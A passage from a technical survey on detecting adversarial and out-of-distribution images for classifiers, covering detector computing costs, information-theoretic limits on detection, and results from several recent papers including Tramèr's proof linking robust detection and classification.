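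The choice of statistic also determines what data the developer must keep while the detector is in use. The Mahalanobis distance needs only averages, but kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality need the vectors of individual images. A second detector that Ojha and colleagues tested looks for the most similar training image, so it needs all 720,000 vectors. Averages can still reveal information about individual patients when a class is small. The mean of three scans of a rare disease is close to a record of those three patients, although the mean of thousands of scans reveals almost nothing about any one of them.

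## Measurements of computing cost, against detectors that read the raw sample

The classifier runs on every input anyway, so a detector that uses its activations adds only the time for its own computations. The logistic regression itself takes almost no time. Computing the statistics can take much longer, and some published detectors take many times as long to run as the classifier they protect.

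### Operations for one image

Nearly all of a network's arithmetic consists of multiply-adds, in which the processor multiplies an activation by a weight and adds the product to a running sum. A convolutional layer with k by k filters, C_in input channels and C_out output channels, on a grid of H by W positions, needs

k² · C_in · C_out · H · W

of them. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels on three colour channels, or 9,408 weights. It applies them at 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions, which takes 118 million multiply-adds. Adding up all the layers for an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 4.09 billion. (The original version, which shrinks the grid slightly earlier in some blocks, needs 3.86 billion.)

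The last hidden layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations. A logistic regression on all of them adds 2,048 multiply-adds, one for every two million the classifier performs. Averaging the channels of every convolutional layer takes about one addition for each of 11.1 million activations, or 0.3% of the classifier's work.

The Mahalanobis distance is expensive only if the developer programs it carelessly. Following the formula literally means multiplying a vector by the 2,048 by 2,048 matrix V⁻¹ once for each class, at 4.2 million multiply-adds a time. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet this comes to 4.2 billion, as much as the classifier itself. But because all classes share V, the developer can split the matrix into V⁻¹ = LᵀL and use

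(h − μ_c)ᵀ · V⁻¹ · (h − μ_c) = ‖L·h − L·μ_c‖².

The vectors L·μ_c don't depend on the input, so the developer computes them in advance. For a new image, the system computes L·h once, which takes 4.2 million multiply-adds, and then its straight-line distance to each of the 1,000 stored vectors, which takes 2 million more. This gives the same result and reduces the total to 6.2 million multiply-adds, or 0.15% of a classifier run.

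The shared matrix also saves memory. At four bytes per number, L and the class means take about 25 megabytes, compared with about 100 for the weights of ResNet-50. A separate full matrix for each of 1,000 classes would need 17 gigabytes and would rule out the shortcut.

### Statistics that need more than one run

The table compares these amounts of computation with those for statistics that need further runs or a search through stored data. All figures are calculations for ResNet-50.

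| Step | Multiply-adds | Share of one classifier run |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on 2,048 activations | 2,048 | 0.00005% |
| Mahalanobis distances, 1,000 classes, shared transformation | 6.2 million | 0.15% |
| Mahalanobis distances, 1,000 classes, computed directly | 4.2 billion | 103% |
| Distances to 100 reference images in all convolutional layers | 1.1 billion | 27% |
| Distances to all 1.28 million training images, last hidden layer | 2.6 billion | 64% |
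| One gradient step on the pixels and a second run | 8 to 12 billion | 200% to 300% |
| 50 dropout runs of the whole network | 204 billion | 5,000% |

The gradient step has a range because a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as one or two forward passes. Working back through the network to find the effect of each pixel takes about as much arithmetic in each layer as the forward pass did. Training also needs the effect of each weight, which takes the same amount again. An attack or a pixel shift doesn't need the weight calculation, but software often does it anyway unless the developer turns it off.

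Dropout runs can take much less computation than the table suggests. VGG16 uses dropout only after its first two fully connected layers, near the end of the network. Everything before the first dropout is identical in all 50 runs, so the system needs to compute it only once. The rest takes 21 million multiply-adds per run, so 50 runs take about 1 billion, or 7% of one full VGG16 run.

For nearest-neighbour methods, memory is often a bigger problem than arithmetic. Storing the last hidden activations of all ImageNet training images takes about 10 gigabytes. Local intrinsic dimensionality, as Ma and colleagues compute it, needs only 100 reference images but compares the input with them at every layer, and the unpooled activations of 100 images in ResNet-50 take up 4.4 gigabytes. Kernel density needs less arithmetic because it uses one layer and only the training images of the predicted class.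 With about 1,300 images per class, the comparison takes 2.6 million multiply-adds.

### Detectors that read the image

In *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022) trained a raw-sample detector with three convolutional layers of 8, 16 and 32 filters and only 5,900 parameters. Its anomaly score is the average size of the activations in its last layer. Training proceeds one layer at a time and pushes this average towards 0.1 for clean images and 2.3 for attacked ones.

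The detector needs no access to the classifier. Moitra and colleagues trained it on ten-step PGD attacks against a ResNet18 and tested it with attacks on other networks. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.97 or higher for PGD and the one-step attack, but about 0.79 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.5 for an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The detector also flagged images with plain random noise, with an AUROC of 0.98. Moitra and colleagues count such noise as an attack, whereas Ma and colleagues labelled noisy images as normal. Using a random 40% of the CIFAR-100 images gave results comparable to using the full set.

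Moitra and colleagues' detector, which reads the raw sample, is smaller than the four activation-reading detectors they compare it with. Those have 213,000 to 525,000 parameters, 36 to 89 times as many. Moitra and colleagues also claim that their detector needs 10 to 100 times fewer operations than all earlier work, but their own numbers don't support this. On CIFAR-10, they list 500,000 operations for their detector and 1.4 to 6 million for the other four, which is 3 to 12 times as many. An older raw-sample detector in the same table needs slightly fewer operations than theirs.

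Their operation count is also hard to reproduce. The parameter count fits 3×3 filters. If these filters move one pixel at a time over a 32×32 CIFAR image, they need 6.1 million multiply-adds. At 224×224 pixels, the same network would need 300 million, which is 7% of the multiply-adds in a ResNet-50 run and about 50 times as many as the Mahalanobis distances need. A network with few parameters can still need a lot of computation, because a convolutional layer uses each weight at every position.

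The same caution applies to hand-designed image features. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes each image with 51 numbers. Nine measure how the image's energy is spread over coarse and fine patterns, 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes, two describe edges and texture, and one measures the distance from a set of normal images. A shallow classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters takes these numbers as input. Its accuracy was 97.8% to 99.75% on attacks it was trained on and 86.2% to 99.6% on others.

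Yang and colleagues compare their parameter count with the roughly one million of conventional deep detectors, which leaves out the work of computing the features. For a 224 by 224 image, a Fourier transform takes about 4 million operations. A texture filter of 15 by 15 pixels takes 11 million, and the method uses several such filters at different scales and angles. With a dozen filters, computing the features would take roughly 3% as many operations as a ResNet-50 run. That is still a small amount of computation, but it depends little on the size of the shallow classifier.

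Detectors at the other extreme run a second large network. Some use a self-supervised encoder, which has learned from unlabelled images to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. BEYOND, for example, checks whether the encoder's outputs for an image and its altered copies stay close together. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of several detectors for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. According to its text, BEYOND's encoder has 22 times as many parameters as the classifier, but its table lists 12 times for BEYOND and 22 times for a different detector, by Mao and colleagues. ResNet-110 has only 1.7 million parameters, and the same encoder would be slightly smaller than ResNet-50.

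### Overhead measured on one machine

Operation counts are only a rough guide to running time. Capelli and colleagues measured the time that several detectors add on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics card, and divided it by the classifier's own running time. A value of 1 means that adding the detector doubles the total time.

| Detector | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| DOC (computed from the softmax output) | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
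| Mahalanobis, one layer | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| MACS | 2.8 | 0.95 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 25 | 47 |
| Feature Squeezing | 290 | 180 |

The one-layer Mahalanobis distance shows that running time doesn't closely track the number of operations. On the vision transformer it handles 768 activations and 100 classes, so even the direct calculation needs only about 0.3% of the classifier's multiply-adds, yet it took 6% of the time. On a graphics card, starting a small calculation and moving its data often takes longer than the calculation itself. On VGG16 the best version of this detector also shifted the pixels with a gradient step. Judging by operation count, that should take at least as long as two further runs of the classifier, but it took only 1.2 times the classifier's running time.

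The multi-layer version repeats the gradient step and the second run for each layer. If it used the same 13 layers of VGG16 and 25 layers of ViT-B/16 as MACS, both measurements come to about 1.9 classifier runs per layer. This is plausible, since early layers require running only part of the network. Nearly all of this computation is optional, because the pixel shifts added little accuracy in the test by Lee and colleagues, and the distances alone need no further runs.

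Feature Squeezing also takes far more computation than its extra runs of the classifier. Using one filtered copy for each of three filters would add about three runs, but the measured overhead on VGG16 was 290. Capelli and colleagues attribute this to one filter, which replaces each pixel with an average over similar patches elsewhere in the image. With only the two simpler filters, the overhead would probably be much closer to the number of extra runs.

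The MACS paper presents its method as needing only a fraction of the overhead of existing methods, which is true against Feature Squeezing and the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector but not against the one-layer distance or DOC. MACS took more than twice as long as the one-layer distance on VGG16 and about 16 times as long on the transformer, where the one-layer distance was also better at detecting scenes. DOC's overhead was thousands of times smaller than that of MACS on both networks, and DOC was slightly better at ranking the classifiers' own errors.

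MACS needs only one forward pass, but it nearly doubled the running time on the transformer and nearly quadrupled it on VGG16. Most of the added time comes from its compression step, which projects a layer's n inputs onto κ directions and takes n·κ multiply-adds. Capelli and colleagues attribute 90% of the overhead on VGG16 and 60% on ViT-B/16 to this step. Averaging the channels first would make n much smaller.

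### Times and operation counts from two other papers

Mumcu and Yilmaz timed their method, Layer Regression, and three others on a desktop computer with an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, averaging over 1,000 ImageNet images. Layer Regression took 0.0004 seconds per image. VLAD, which uses CLIP to check the classifier's answer, took 0.14 seconds, a defence that denoises and enlarges the image took 0.26 seconds, and EPS-AD took 3.0 seconds.

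Mumcu and Yilmaz write that their method runs 1.3 million times faster than EPS-AD, but the times they report give a ratio of 7,500. In their smaller test, the two methods were about equally accurate. The 0.4 milliseconds they report for their method is less than a single image usually needs to pass through a network as deep as ResNet-50, so it probably covers only the small prediction network and not the classifier run that supplies its inputs. Leaving out that run is fair if the classifier runs anyway, but it would mislead someone who wants to screen images without classifying them.

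EPS-AD is also an unusually slow baseline, because it averages over many disturbed versions of the image. Comparing against a small convolutional detector, like the one by Moitra and colleagues, would have shown a much smaller difference in time and perhaps a larger one in accuracy.

*A Few Large Shifts* combines two tests that need very different amounts of computation. In the first, small networks reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from the last hidden layer, and a large error suggests an attack. This is Layer Regression in reverse and needs one forward pass. The second test runs the classifier again on up to six transformed copies of the image and checks whether the answer changes more than the activations do. Together the tests have 2.6 million parameters, 1.5 times as many as the classifier, and Yun and colleagues report that they take 0.49 billion operations.

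They call this overhead negligible. ResNet-110 needs about 0.25 billion multiply-adds for one CIFAR-10 image, so the detector needs about as much computation as one classifier run if a multiply-add counts as two operations, or two runs if it counts as one. A graph-based detector in the same comparison needs only 0.29 billion operations, though it has three times as many parameters.

The comparison may also treat the methods unequally. Yun and colleagues give 0.72 billion operations for BEYOND and mention that it uses up to 50 altered copies of each image. An encoder uses each weight at least once per copy, so 50 copies and 20.6 million parameters need over a billion multiply-adds, and a convolutional encoder needs far more. The 0.72 billion must therefore cover fewer copies. The 0.49 billion they give for their own detector can cover at most two transformed copies, not six. In their tests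 a single copy worked almost as well as four, so a version of their detector that needs little computation is realistic.

The first test alone would need even less computation. Fully connected networks use each parameter once per image, so even if all 2.6 million parameters belonged to the reconstruction networks, they would add only about 1% to the classifier's work. On CIFAR-10, this test had an AUROC of 0.97 for PGD and 0.85 for Square, an attack that needs only the classifier's output scores. Adding the second test raised these to 0.99 and 0.96. The extra runs therefore improve detection, mostly of attacks that leave the inner layers almost undisturbed.

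### Making the anomalies

Each foreign image needs one classifier run, to record the statistics. Attacked images need far more computation, because each step of an iterative attack uses a forward and a backward pass, which together take as much computation as two or three forward passes. A ten-step attack therefore takes the equivalent of 20 to 30 classifier runs per image, and the 50-step attack that Ma and colleagues used takes 100 to 150.

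Suppose a developer wants 10,000 clean and 10,000 attacked images for a detector on ResNet-50.

- Making the attacked images with ten steps each takes 200,000 to 300,000 classifier runs.
- Recording the statistic vectors takes 20,000 runs.
- Fitting a logistic regression on ten statistics, with 1,000 passes over the data, takes about 0.4 billion multiply-adds, or a tenth of one run.

The attack thus accounts for more than 90% of the work, and the fitting adds little. Even so, a graphics card that does 1,000 runs per second would finish in about five minutes. Developers often run the Carlini–Wagner attack for 1,000 steps or more, and at 1,000 steps the same 10,000 images would take six to eight hours.

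If the detector then adds 0.15% to the computation of each classifier run, it has to process between 130 and 200 million images before running it has taken more computation than making the ten-step attacks. A detector that doubles the running time reaches that point after 200,000 to 300,000 images. For a hospital with a few thousand scans a month, preparing the 0.15% detector may take more computation than running it. A large photo service would care almost entirely about the computation needed to run the detector.

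Raw-sample detectors that learn from attacked images also require computing time to generate the attacks. Moitra and colleagues needed ten-step attacks, and trained each of the three layers with 500 passes over the data. This took one to two hours on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, compared with seconds for a logistic regression. Raw-sample detectors have an advantage when the classifier changes. This detector also caught PGD attacks made on networks it had not seen in training, so a developer could probably keep it instead of fitting a new one.

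Detectors fitted to clean data don't require a developer to generate attacks. For Layer Regression on ImageNet, a developer can run the 40,000 clean images through ResNet-50 once and store the 8,330 selected activations and 2,048 target values for each. These take up about 1.7 gigabytes, and training the small network needs no further classifier runs. MACS also needs no attacks, but it requires more one-time computation because it has to factorise the weights of each selected layer and cluster the training images.

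### Which savings compare like with like

A fair comparison uses the same classifier and hardware, compares detectors at about the same accuracy, and counts the classifier's own run consistently. The measurements by Capelli and colleagues meet every condition except similar accuracy, and readers can check the accuracy differences in the paper's AUROCs. However, they cover only detectors that use the classifier, with no independent network that reads the image. Mumcu and Yilmaz include such a network and make their comparison with EPS-AD at similar accuracy on the same computer, but this covers only one raw-sample method, which requires a great deal of computation. Parameter counts, which Yang and colleagues emphasise, are useful for judging memory use but are a poor substitute for measuring time or operations.

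Whether the classifier's run should count toward a detector's computation depends on the system. Moitra and colleagues object that detectors based on activations always need the classifier and therefore have a high overhead. This objection is good where the classifier runs on another company's server and returns only a label, or where a camera has to decide which images are worth sending. It is weaker where every accepted image goes through the classifier anyway, because screening first saves only the runs on rejected images. A filter that uses 7% as much computation as a ResNet-50 run would have to reject more than 7% of all images to save any computation, and few services receive that many bad inputs.

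## Theory: what the forward pass no longer contains

Ten statistics can't contain everything in an image of 150,528 numbers. If the classifier discards whatever distinguishes an anomaly from clean data, no detector can recover it, however much training data it gets. But a developer can address limits that come from having too few training examples or using a linear detector.

### The data-processing inequality

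Let y indicate whether an input is an anomaly, x be the input and s its statistic vector. The classifier computes s from x alone, without knowing y. The data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, is then

I(s; y) ≤ I(x; y).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If half of all inputs are anomalies, y has one bit of uncertainty. An image that determines y provides the full bit, but a statistic vector provides no information about y if it has the same distribution for clean inputs and anomalies.

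Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching result that the best possible two-class classifier reading s makes at least as many errors as the best one reading x. This is because a classifier that has x can compute s and apply any rule based on it, but one that has only s usually can't recover x. A detector that reads only s gives the same p to any two inputs with the same statistic vector, whether it is a logistic regression or a huge neural network.

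Suppose a factory's classifier sorts steel parts by shape. Its developers recoloured the training photographs at random, and its first layer now averages the red, green and blue values of each pixel. A normal part has pixels of about (120, 110, 100). An overheated part of the same shape is bluish, with pixels of about (80, 110, 140). Both average 110, so every activation is the same for the two parts. A detector that reads these activations has an AUROC of 0.5 on overheated parts, while a raw-sample detector could flag parts with more blue than red.

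This loss does no harm if the detector only has to catch wrong answers about shape, because the classifier still gets the shape right. The loss matters if the detector also has to find damaged parts.

Real networks seldom discard colour so completely, but the last step is certain to lose some information. If a classifier has 2,048 activations in its last hidden layer and ten classes, it reduces those activations to ten logits, so the activations can change in at least 2,038 independent directions without changing any logit.

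### How overlap limits detection

Usually the statistics of clean inputs and anomalies overlap partly. At any threshold, the detector flags some set A of statistic vectors. Its detection rate is the probability P_a(A) that an anomaly's vector falls in A, and its false-positive rate is the same probability P_c(A) for clean inputs. The difference between the two rates obeys

P_a(A) − P_c(A) ≤ TV = ½ · Σ_s |P_a(s) − P_c(s)|,

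where the sum runs over all possible vectors and becomes an integral for continuous statistics. TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

Suppose a statistic is low, medium or high with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for clean inputs and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for anomalies. The total variation distance between the two distributions is ½ · (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.4, which is the largest possible difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate for any rule based on this statistic. Flagging medium and high values reaches this limit, with a detection rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 30%.

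For a continuous example, suppose a statistic is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 on clean inputs and δ > 0 on anomalies. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then 2Φ(δ/2) − 1 and the AUROC is Φ(δ/√2), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a.

| Shift δ, in standard deviations | Total variation distance | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
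|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 91% |

With a shift of one standard deviation, the bound allows a detection rate of up to 43% at 5% false positives, but the true maximum is 26%. The bound is reached only at a threshold of 0.5, where the detector catches 69% of anomalies and flags 31% of clean inputs. At every false-positive rate, the best rule flags the values that are most common among anomalies relative to clean inputs. Here those are the highest values, so more training data or a more complex detector can't improve on 26%.

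Combining statistics can raise the detection rate, but copies of the same statistic add nothing. Four independent statistics, each shifted by one standard deviation, detect as well together as a single statistic shifted by √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 standard deviations. The detection rate rises from 26% with one statistic to 64% with all four.

### Why less information can give a better detector

The data-processing inequality implies that the best detector using the raw sample is at least as good as the best detector using statistics computed from it. This applies to ideal detectors, which know the two distributions exactly. Real detectors have to estimate the distributions from limited examples, so a detector using only the statistics can do better in practice, as when the linear classifier of Ojha and colleagues beat networks trained on the full images.

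Turgeman and Tirer work out the price of this estimation in a simple model. Two groups of inputs form round clouds in d dimensions, with the same variance σ² in every direction and centres at μ and −μ. A classifier estimates each centre from N examples and assigns a new input to the nearer one. Its error rate is approximately

Q( √S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4S·N²)) ),

where S = ‖μ‖²/σ² measures how well separated the groups are, and Q(a) is the chance that a standard normal number exceeds a. With unlimited data the error rate falls to Q(√S). With limited data it rises with d, because each extra dimension adds another coordinate of the centres to estimate.

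Suppose the two groups are clean inputs and anomalies, with S = 4 and 1,000 training examples of each. The lowest possible error rate is 2.3%. A classifier that reads all 150,528 pixel values has an error rate of 33%. One that reads 100 numbers that preserve the whole separation has an error rate of 2.3%, almost exactly the minimum. If the reduction to 100 numbers loses half of S, the error rate is 8.1%. The pixel classifier matches this lossy version at about 19,000 examples of each group, when both have an error rate of 7.9%, and with more examples it is better.

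Turgeman and Tirer prove that in their model, with equal numbers of examples from both groups, a suitable reduction lowers the approximate error rate for every finite N. They choose a reduction that keeps the distance between the centres unchanged, and show that a developer can learn one from enough unlabelled data. A classifier's forward pass has no such guarantee, because its training preserves what separates cats from trucks, which may or may not separate clean images from anomalies.

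They also tested noisy photographs from a hundred classes. An encoder reduced each image to 256 numbers, and a small network trained on those numbers made fewer errors than a ResNet-50 trained on the noisy images. The encoder had learned from all the noisy images without their labels, so the small network benefited from more images than the labelled ones it was trained on. The linear classifier of Ojha and colleagues benefited in the same way from CLIP's training data.

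### What a linear detector misses

A linear detector can miss a difference that is present in the statistics. Suppose a statistic has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean inputs, and half of the anomalies shift its mean to 3 while the other half shift it to −3. Its average over all anomalies is still 0, so a logistic regression gives it a weight of zero and returns the same p for every input, which yields an AUROC of 0.5. If the detector uses the statistic's absolute value instead, the AUROC is 0.97, and it catches 85% of the anomalies at a false-positive rate of 5%.

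The top softmax probability can behave like this when one detector has to catch both errors and strong attacks. Adding the square of each statistic to the vector lets the regression flag both unusually high and unusually low values. Distances from clean data already capture both, because they measure the size of a deviation but not its direction.

Some anomalies also appear only in a combination of statistics. Suppose one statistic is positive when an early layer's activations resemble those for apes and negative when they resemble those for bears, and a second does the same for a late layer. The two signs agree on clean images and differ on attacked ones. If apes and bears are equally common, each statistic has the same distribution on clean and attacked images, and a linear detector on the two finds no difference, but their product separates clean from attacked images perfectly.

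Adding every square and product turns ten statistics into 65. With 200 examples, the average extra loss from having to estimate the weights, given earlier as (d + 1)/(2n), rises from about 0.03 to 0.17. A developer with a few dozen anomalies will usually do better choosing one or two combinations by hand.

### Do supervised classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to detecting foreign inputs with a classifier trained only on its own classes. Such a classifier learns what distinguishes those classes from one another, but its training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. Detectors that use its logits measure whether it is unsure which class to choose, and those that use distances measure whether its activations are unusual. Neither measures whether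 the input came from a different distribution.

A ResNet-18 trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. A network doesn't need any feature that separates cats from dogs to tell cats from airplanes and trucks. The activations for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

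Logits can also be unreliable for detecting bad inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure about them even though they are clean. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the clean set, the AUROC for detecting foreign images was about 0.6. Conversely, networks were as confident about striped textures as about clean photographs.

They also tried to measure how much error no detector could remove. For each of several ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier on the last hidden activations of clean and foreign images and tested it on new images from the same sources. They call this classifier an oracle because it trains on the same kinds of anomalies it has to detect. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as irreducible error. On a difficult set of foreign images, this gap was above 5 percentage points even for DINOv2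 ViT-G/14, a very large network trained on internet-scale data.

"Irreducible" is too strong, since the oracle is linear and reads only one layer. A nonlinear detector might find more in the same activations, and earlier layers may contain information that the last one has lost. But like many of the detectors described so far, the oracle is a linear model fitted on activations with labelled anomalies. Li and colleagues therefore accept that such a detector can work well if the developer has the right anomalies to train it on.

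They doubt that a developer will have them. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one foreign dataset worsened detection of others. In another experiment, they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers to train a third class for everything else. The network rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

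*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) makes the related objection that, on the usual tests, a detector that has only learned to recognise one foreign dataset will do equally well on new images from that dataset. The paper proposes testing the detector on a foreign dataset it has never seen, as described earlier.

Li and colleagues' argument means that detection can't be guaranteed, but it can still succeed. Training doesn't require a classifier to preserve the difference between clean and foreign inputs, but the classifier often preserves it anyway, because features that separate many classes also respond to other things. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) fitted linear detectors with labelled foreign examples across 19 settings and seven datasets, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.87 to 1.00. With newsgroup posts about Mac hardware as the foreign class, the detector fitted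 with labelled examples reached 0.88, so the forward pass still contained the difference, but detectors fitted on clean data alone reached only 0.51 to 0.60.

That paper's title overstates the contrast. With memos as the foreign class, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.94 without any labelled anomalies, and the supervised detector reached 0.985. The supervised detector also had more information than one forward pass provides, because Balachandran ran the network 26 times per input and switched off different parts of it in 25 of those runs.

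The same experiments show that a detector can score poorly because of a flaw in the test. In the first version of the memo test, one unsupervised detector had an AUROC of 0.326. Balachandran found that the network's training data and the detector's clean data both included memos, so the detector was correctly classifying them as familiar. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

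Sometimes the activations contain very little information that would reveal an anomaly. *MOOD* (2026) tested networks that predict material properties, across 264 settings. Even detectors trained on labelled anomalies had a mean AUROC of only 0.543 if linear and 0.542 if they were small neural networks. Before choosing a detector, a developer can test whether a supervised model separates a sample of anomalies from clean data. If it can't, an unsupervised score on the same activations is unlikely to do better.

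### What training removes

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can remove the features a detector needs. It studies classifiers whose training images all come from one source, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. Every class shares the look of that source, so features that distinguish a slide from a street scene don't help tell the classes apart. Training therefore does little to preserve those features, and random colour changes to the training images suppress some of them.

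To measure the loss, they compute the variances λ_i of the activations along their main directions, divide each by the total to get shares q_i, and take the effective rank

r = exp(−Σ q_i · log q_i).

Two directions with equal variance give r = 2, and a 90–10 split of the variance gives r = 1.4. In six of the eight datasets, r was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, although the ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations in its last hidden layer. Nearly all the variation between clean images was variation between classes. The extreme form of this is neural collapse, in which all images of a class produce the same activations and the class means lie as far apart as possible, at angles of 120 degrees for three classes.

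Yang and colleagues prove that clean and foreign images have nearly the same distances and output scores if they look alike in the directions that separate the classes and have very little activity in all other directions. The proofs give upper limits on the difference between the scores, but Yang and colleagues do not claim that these limits are tight or that every possible scoring rule would fail.

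The lost signal is often still present but faint. In 38 of 40 tests with ordinary training, foreign images had more activity outside the class directions than clean images did. If clean images have a standard deviation of 0.01 in one such direction and a foreign image deviates by 0.05, that deviation adds (0.05/0.01)² = 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. But developers often add a small constant to every variance to keep the covariance matrix stable when they have too little data. With a constant of 0.01, the same deviation adds only 0.0025/0.0101 ≈ 0.25, which hides the anomaly.

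Yang and colleagues' remedy is to train the classifier to reproduce features from DINOv2 while it learns its classes. They first remove from those features the directions that separate the classes. They discard DINOv2 after training, so the classifier takes no longer to run. At a threshold that passes 95% of clean images, the share of images from other sources that the Mahalanobis detector missed fell by 11.6 percentage points, averaged over the eight datasets. This is another reply to Li and colleagues, though it only helps developers who can retrain the classifier.

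DINOv2 on its own had the opposite weakness, missing 81% of images from unfamiliar classes within the same source but only 1% of images from other sources. General-purpose features distinguish tissue slides from other pictures much better than they distinguish unfamiliar tissues from familiar ones.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, January 2026) showed how much the training method affects detection even when the network and the data stay the same. It tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, using eight sets of foreign images. Detection improved as classification accuracy rose to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original training method, then declined slightly as accuracy rose further.

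The decline above 76.2% accuracy was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.08 between accuracy and AUROC, where −1 would mean that every gain in accuracy came with a loss in detection. Many of the less accurate networks had been trained to resist adversarial examples, so the rise below that point may be due to this training rather than to accuracy. The differences between combinations of training method and detector matter more. Methods that blend training images, such as MixUp and CutMix, compressed the activations and increased the overlap between clean and foreign images. Some detectors then became much less accurate, while others hardly changed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier likewise found that the best detector depended largely on the features the network had learned.

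None of the 21 detectors fits its weights on labelled anomalies, so the results don't show whether compressed activations have lost the information or it has only moved to directions that these scores give little or no weight.

### Do earlier layers keep what the last one drops?

By the data-processing inequality, a complete earlier layer contains at least as much information about anomalies as any layer computed from it. This is no longer guaranteed once a developer compresses the layers. For example, the channel means of layer 5 don't determine those of layer 9, so either set can contain information that the other lacks.

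In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) argue that intermediate layers are as informative as the last hidden one. Their detector averages the channels of several layers and scales each resulting vector to length 1. At each layer, it finds the new image's highest cosine similarity to any class average, then averages these similarities over the layers. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, its mean AUROC over five foreign datasets was 0.950, compared with 0.927 for the next best method, which also uses several layers, and about 0.92 for the best method that uses the last hidden layer.

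On ImageNet, the multi-layer method ranked first with ResNet-50. With RegNet, it was 3.5 percentage points behind ReAct, which limits unusually high activations in the last hidden layer. The comparisons support using several layers, but the other methods also compute their scores differently, so the gains can't be attributed to the extra layers alone.

Reading earlier layers can't recover all the lost information. In the steel example, the first layer averages the colours, so the difference is missing from every activation. Where the loss is gradual, early layers may keep the colour but spread it over many positions and channels, and a linear detector that reads only a few averages may still miss it. Adding one or two statistics computed directly from the pixels, such as average redness and blueness, would solve the steel problem with almost no extra computation.

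### Detecting attacks is about as hard as resisting them

Detecting adversarial examples has a further limit, which applies whether the detector uses pixels or activations. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a robust detector can be used to build a robust classifier.

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system that returns either a label or a rejection. The system is robust on a clean image x, up to distance ε, if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered image within ε of x. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, so a system can't be robust by rejecting everything.

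From such a system Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects. Given an image x̂ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x, it works as follows:

- If the system labels x̂, return that label.
- If the system rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return its label.

The search always succeeds, because the original x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. Any image x' that the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so an accepted x' must have the correct label. If the detector's limit is 8 brightness levels per pixel, the new classifier resists changes of up to 4.

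Nobody could run this classifier by checking every candidate image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and if each can move by up to 4 levels in either direction, there are about 10^2931 candidates. But the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, not of computing power, currently limits robust classifiers. He therefore considers an extraordinary claim about detection as surprising as the corresponding claim about classification.

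Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Twelve reported results that would imply a classifier far more robust than the best known at the time. For the CIFAR-10 detector of Lee and colleagues, the results imply at least 81% accuracy against changes of 20 brightness levels, counting a rejected attack as a success. The best classifier Tramèr could find reached 59% against changes half that size. For the detector of Ma and colleagues on handwritten digits, the corresponding figures were 99% and 72%.

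Most of these papers had tested a fixed list of attacks, and Tramèr read their results as estimates of the worst case. The objection does not apply to a paper that claims only to detect the attacks it tested. But anyone who concludes from such tests that a detector will stop all small changes is implicitly claiming a breakthrough in classification.

The theorem doesn't rule out robust detectors. Human vision suggests that robust classification is possible, and then robust detection should be too. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε. Both conversions need an impractical search, so detection may still take much less computation than classification, even if it needs about as much data. Among systems with mathematically proven robustness, the two tasks were nearly equivalent. A detector reached 37% accuracy for changes of 8 levels,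 and a classifier reached 39% for changes of 4.

The proof requires a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of neighbouring pixels an attacker has altered, doesn't have this property. The theorem also doesn't apply to house numbers, fog or ordinary errors, where nobody is searching for the worst case. A detector that fails against the worst possible change can still catch attackers who don't know about it.

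## Tests against attackers who know the detector

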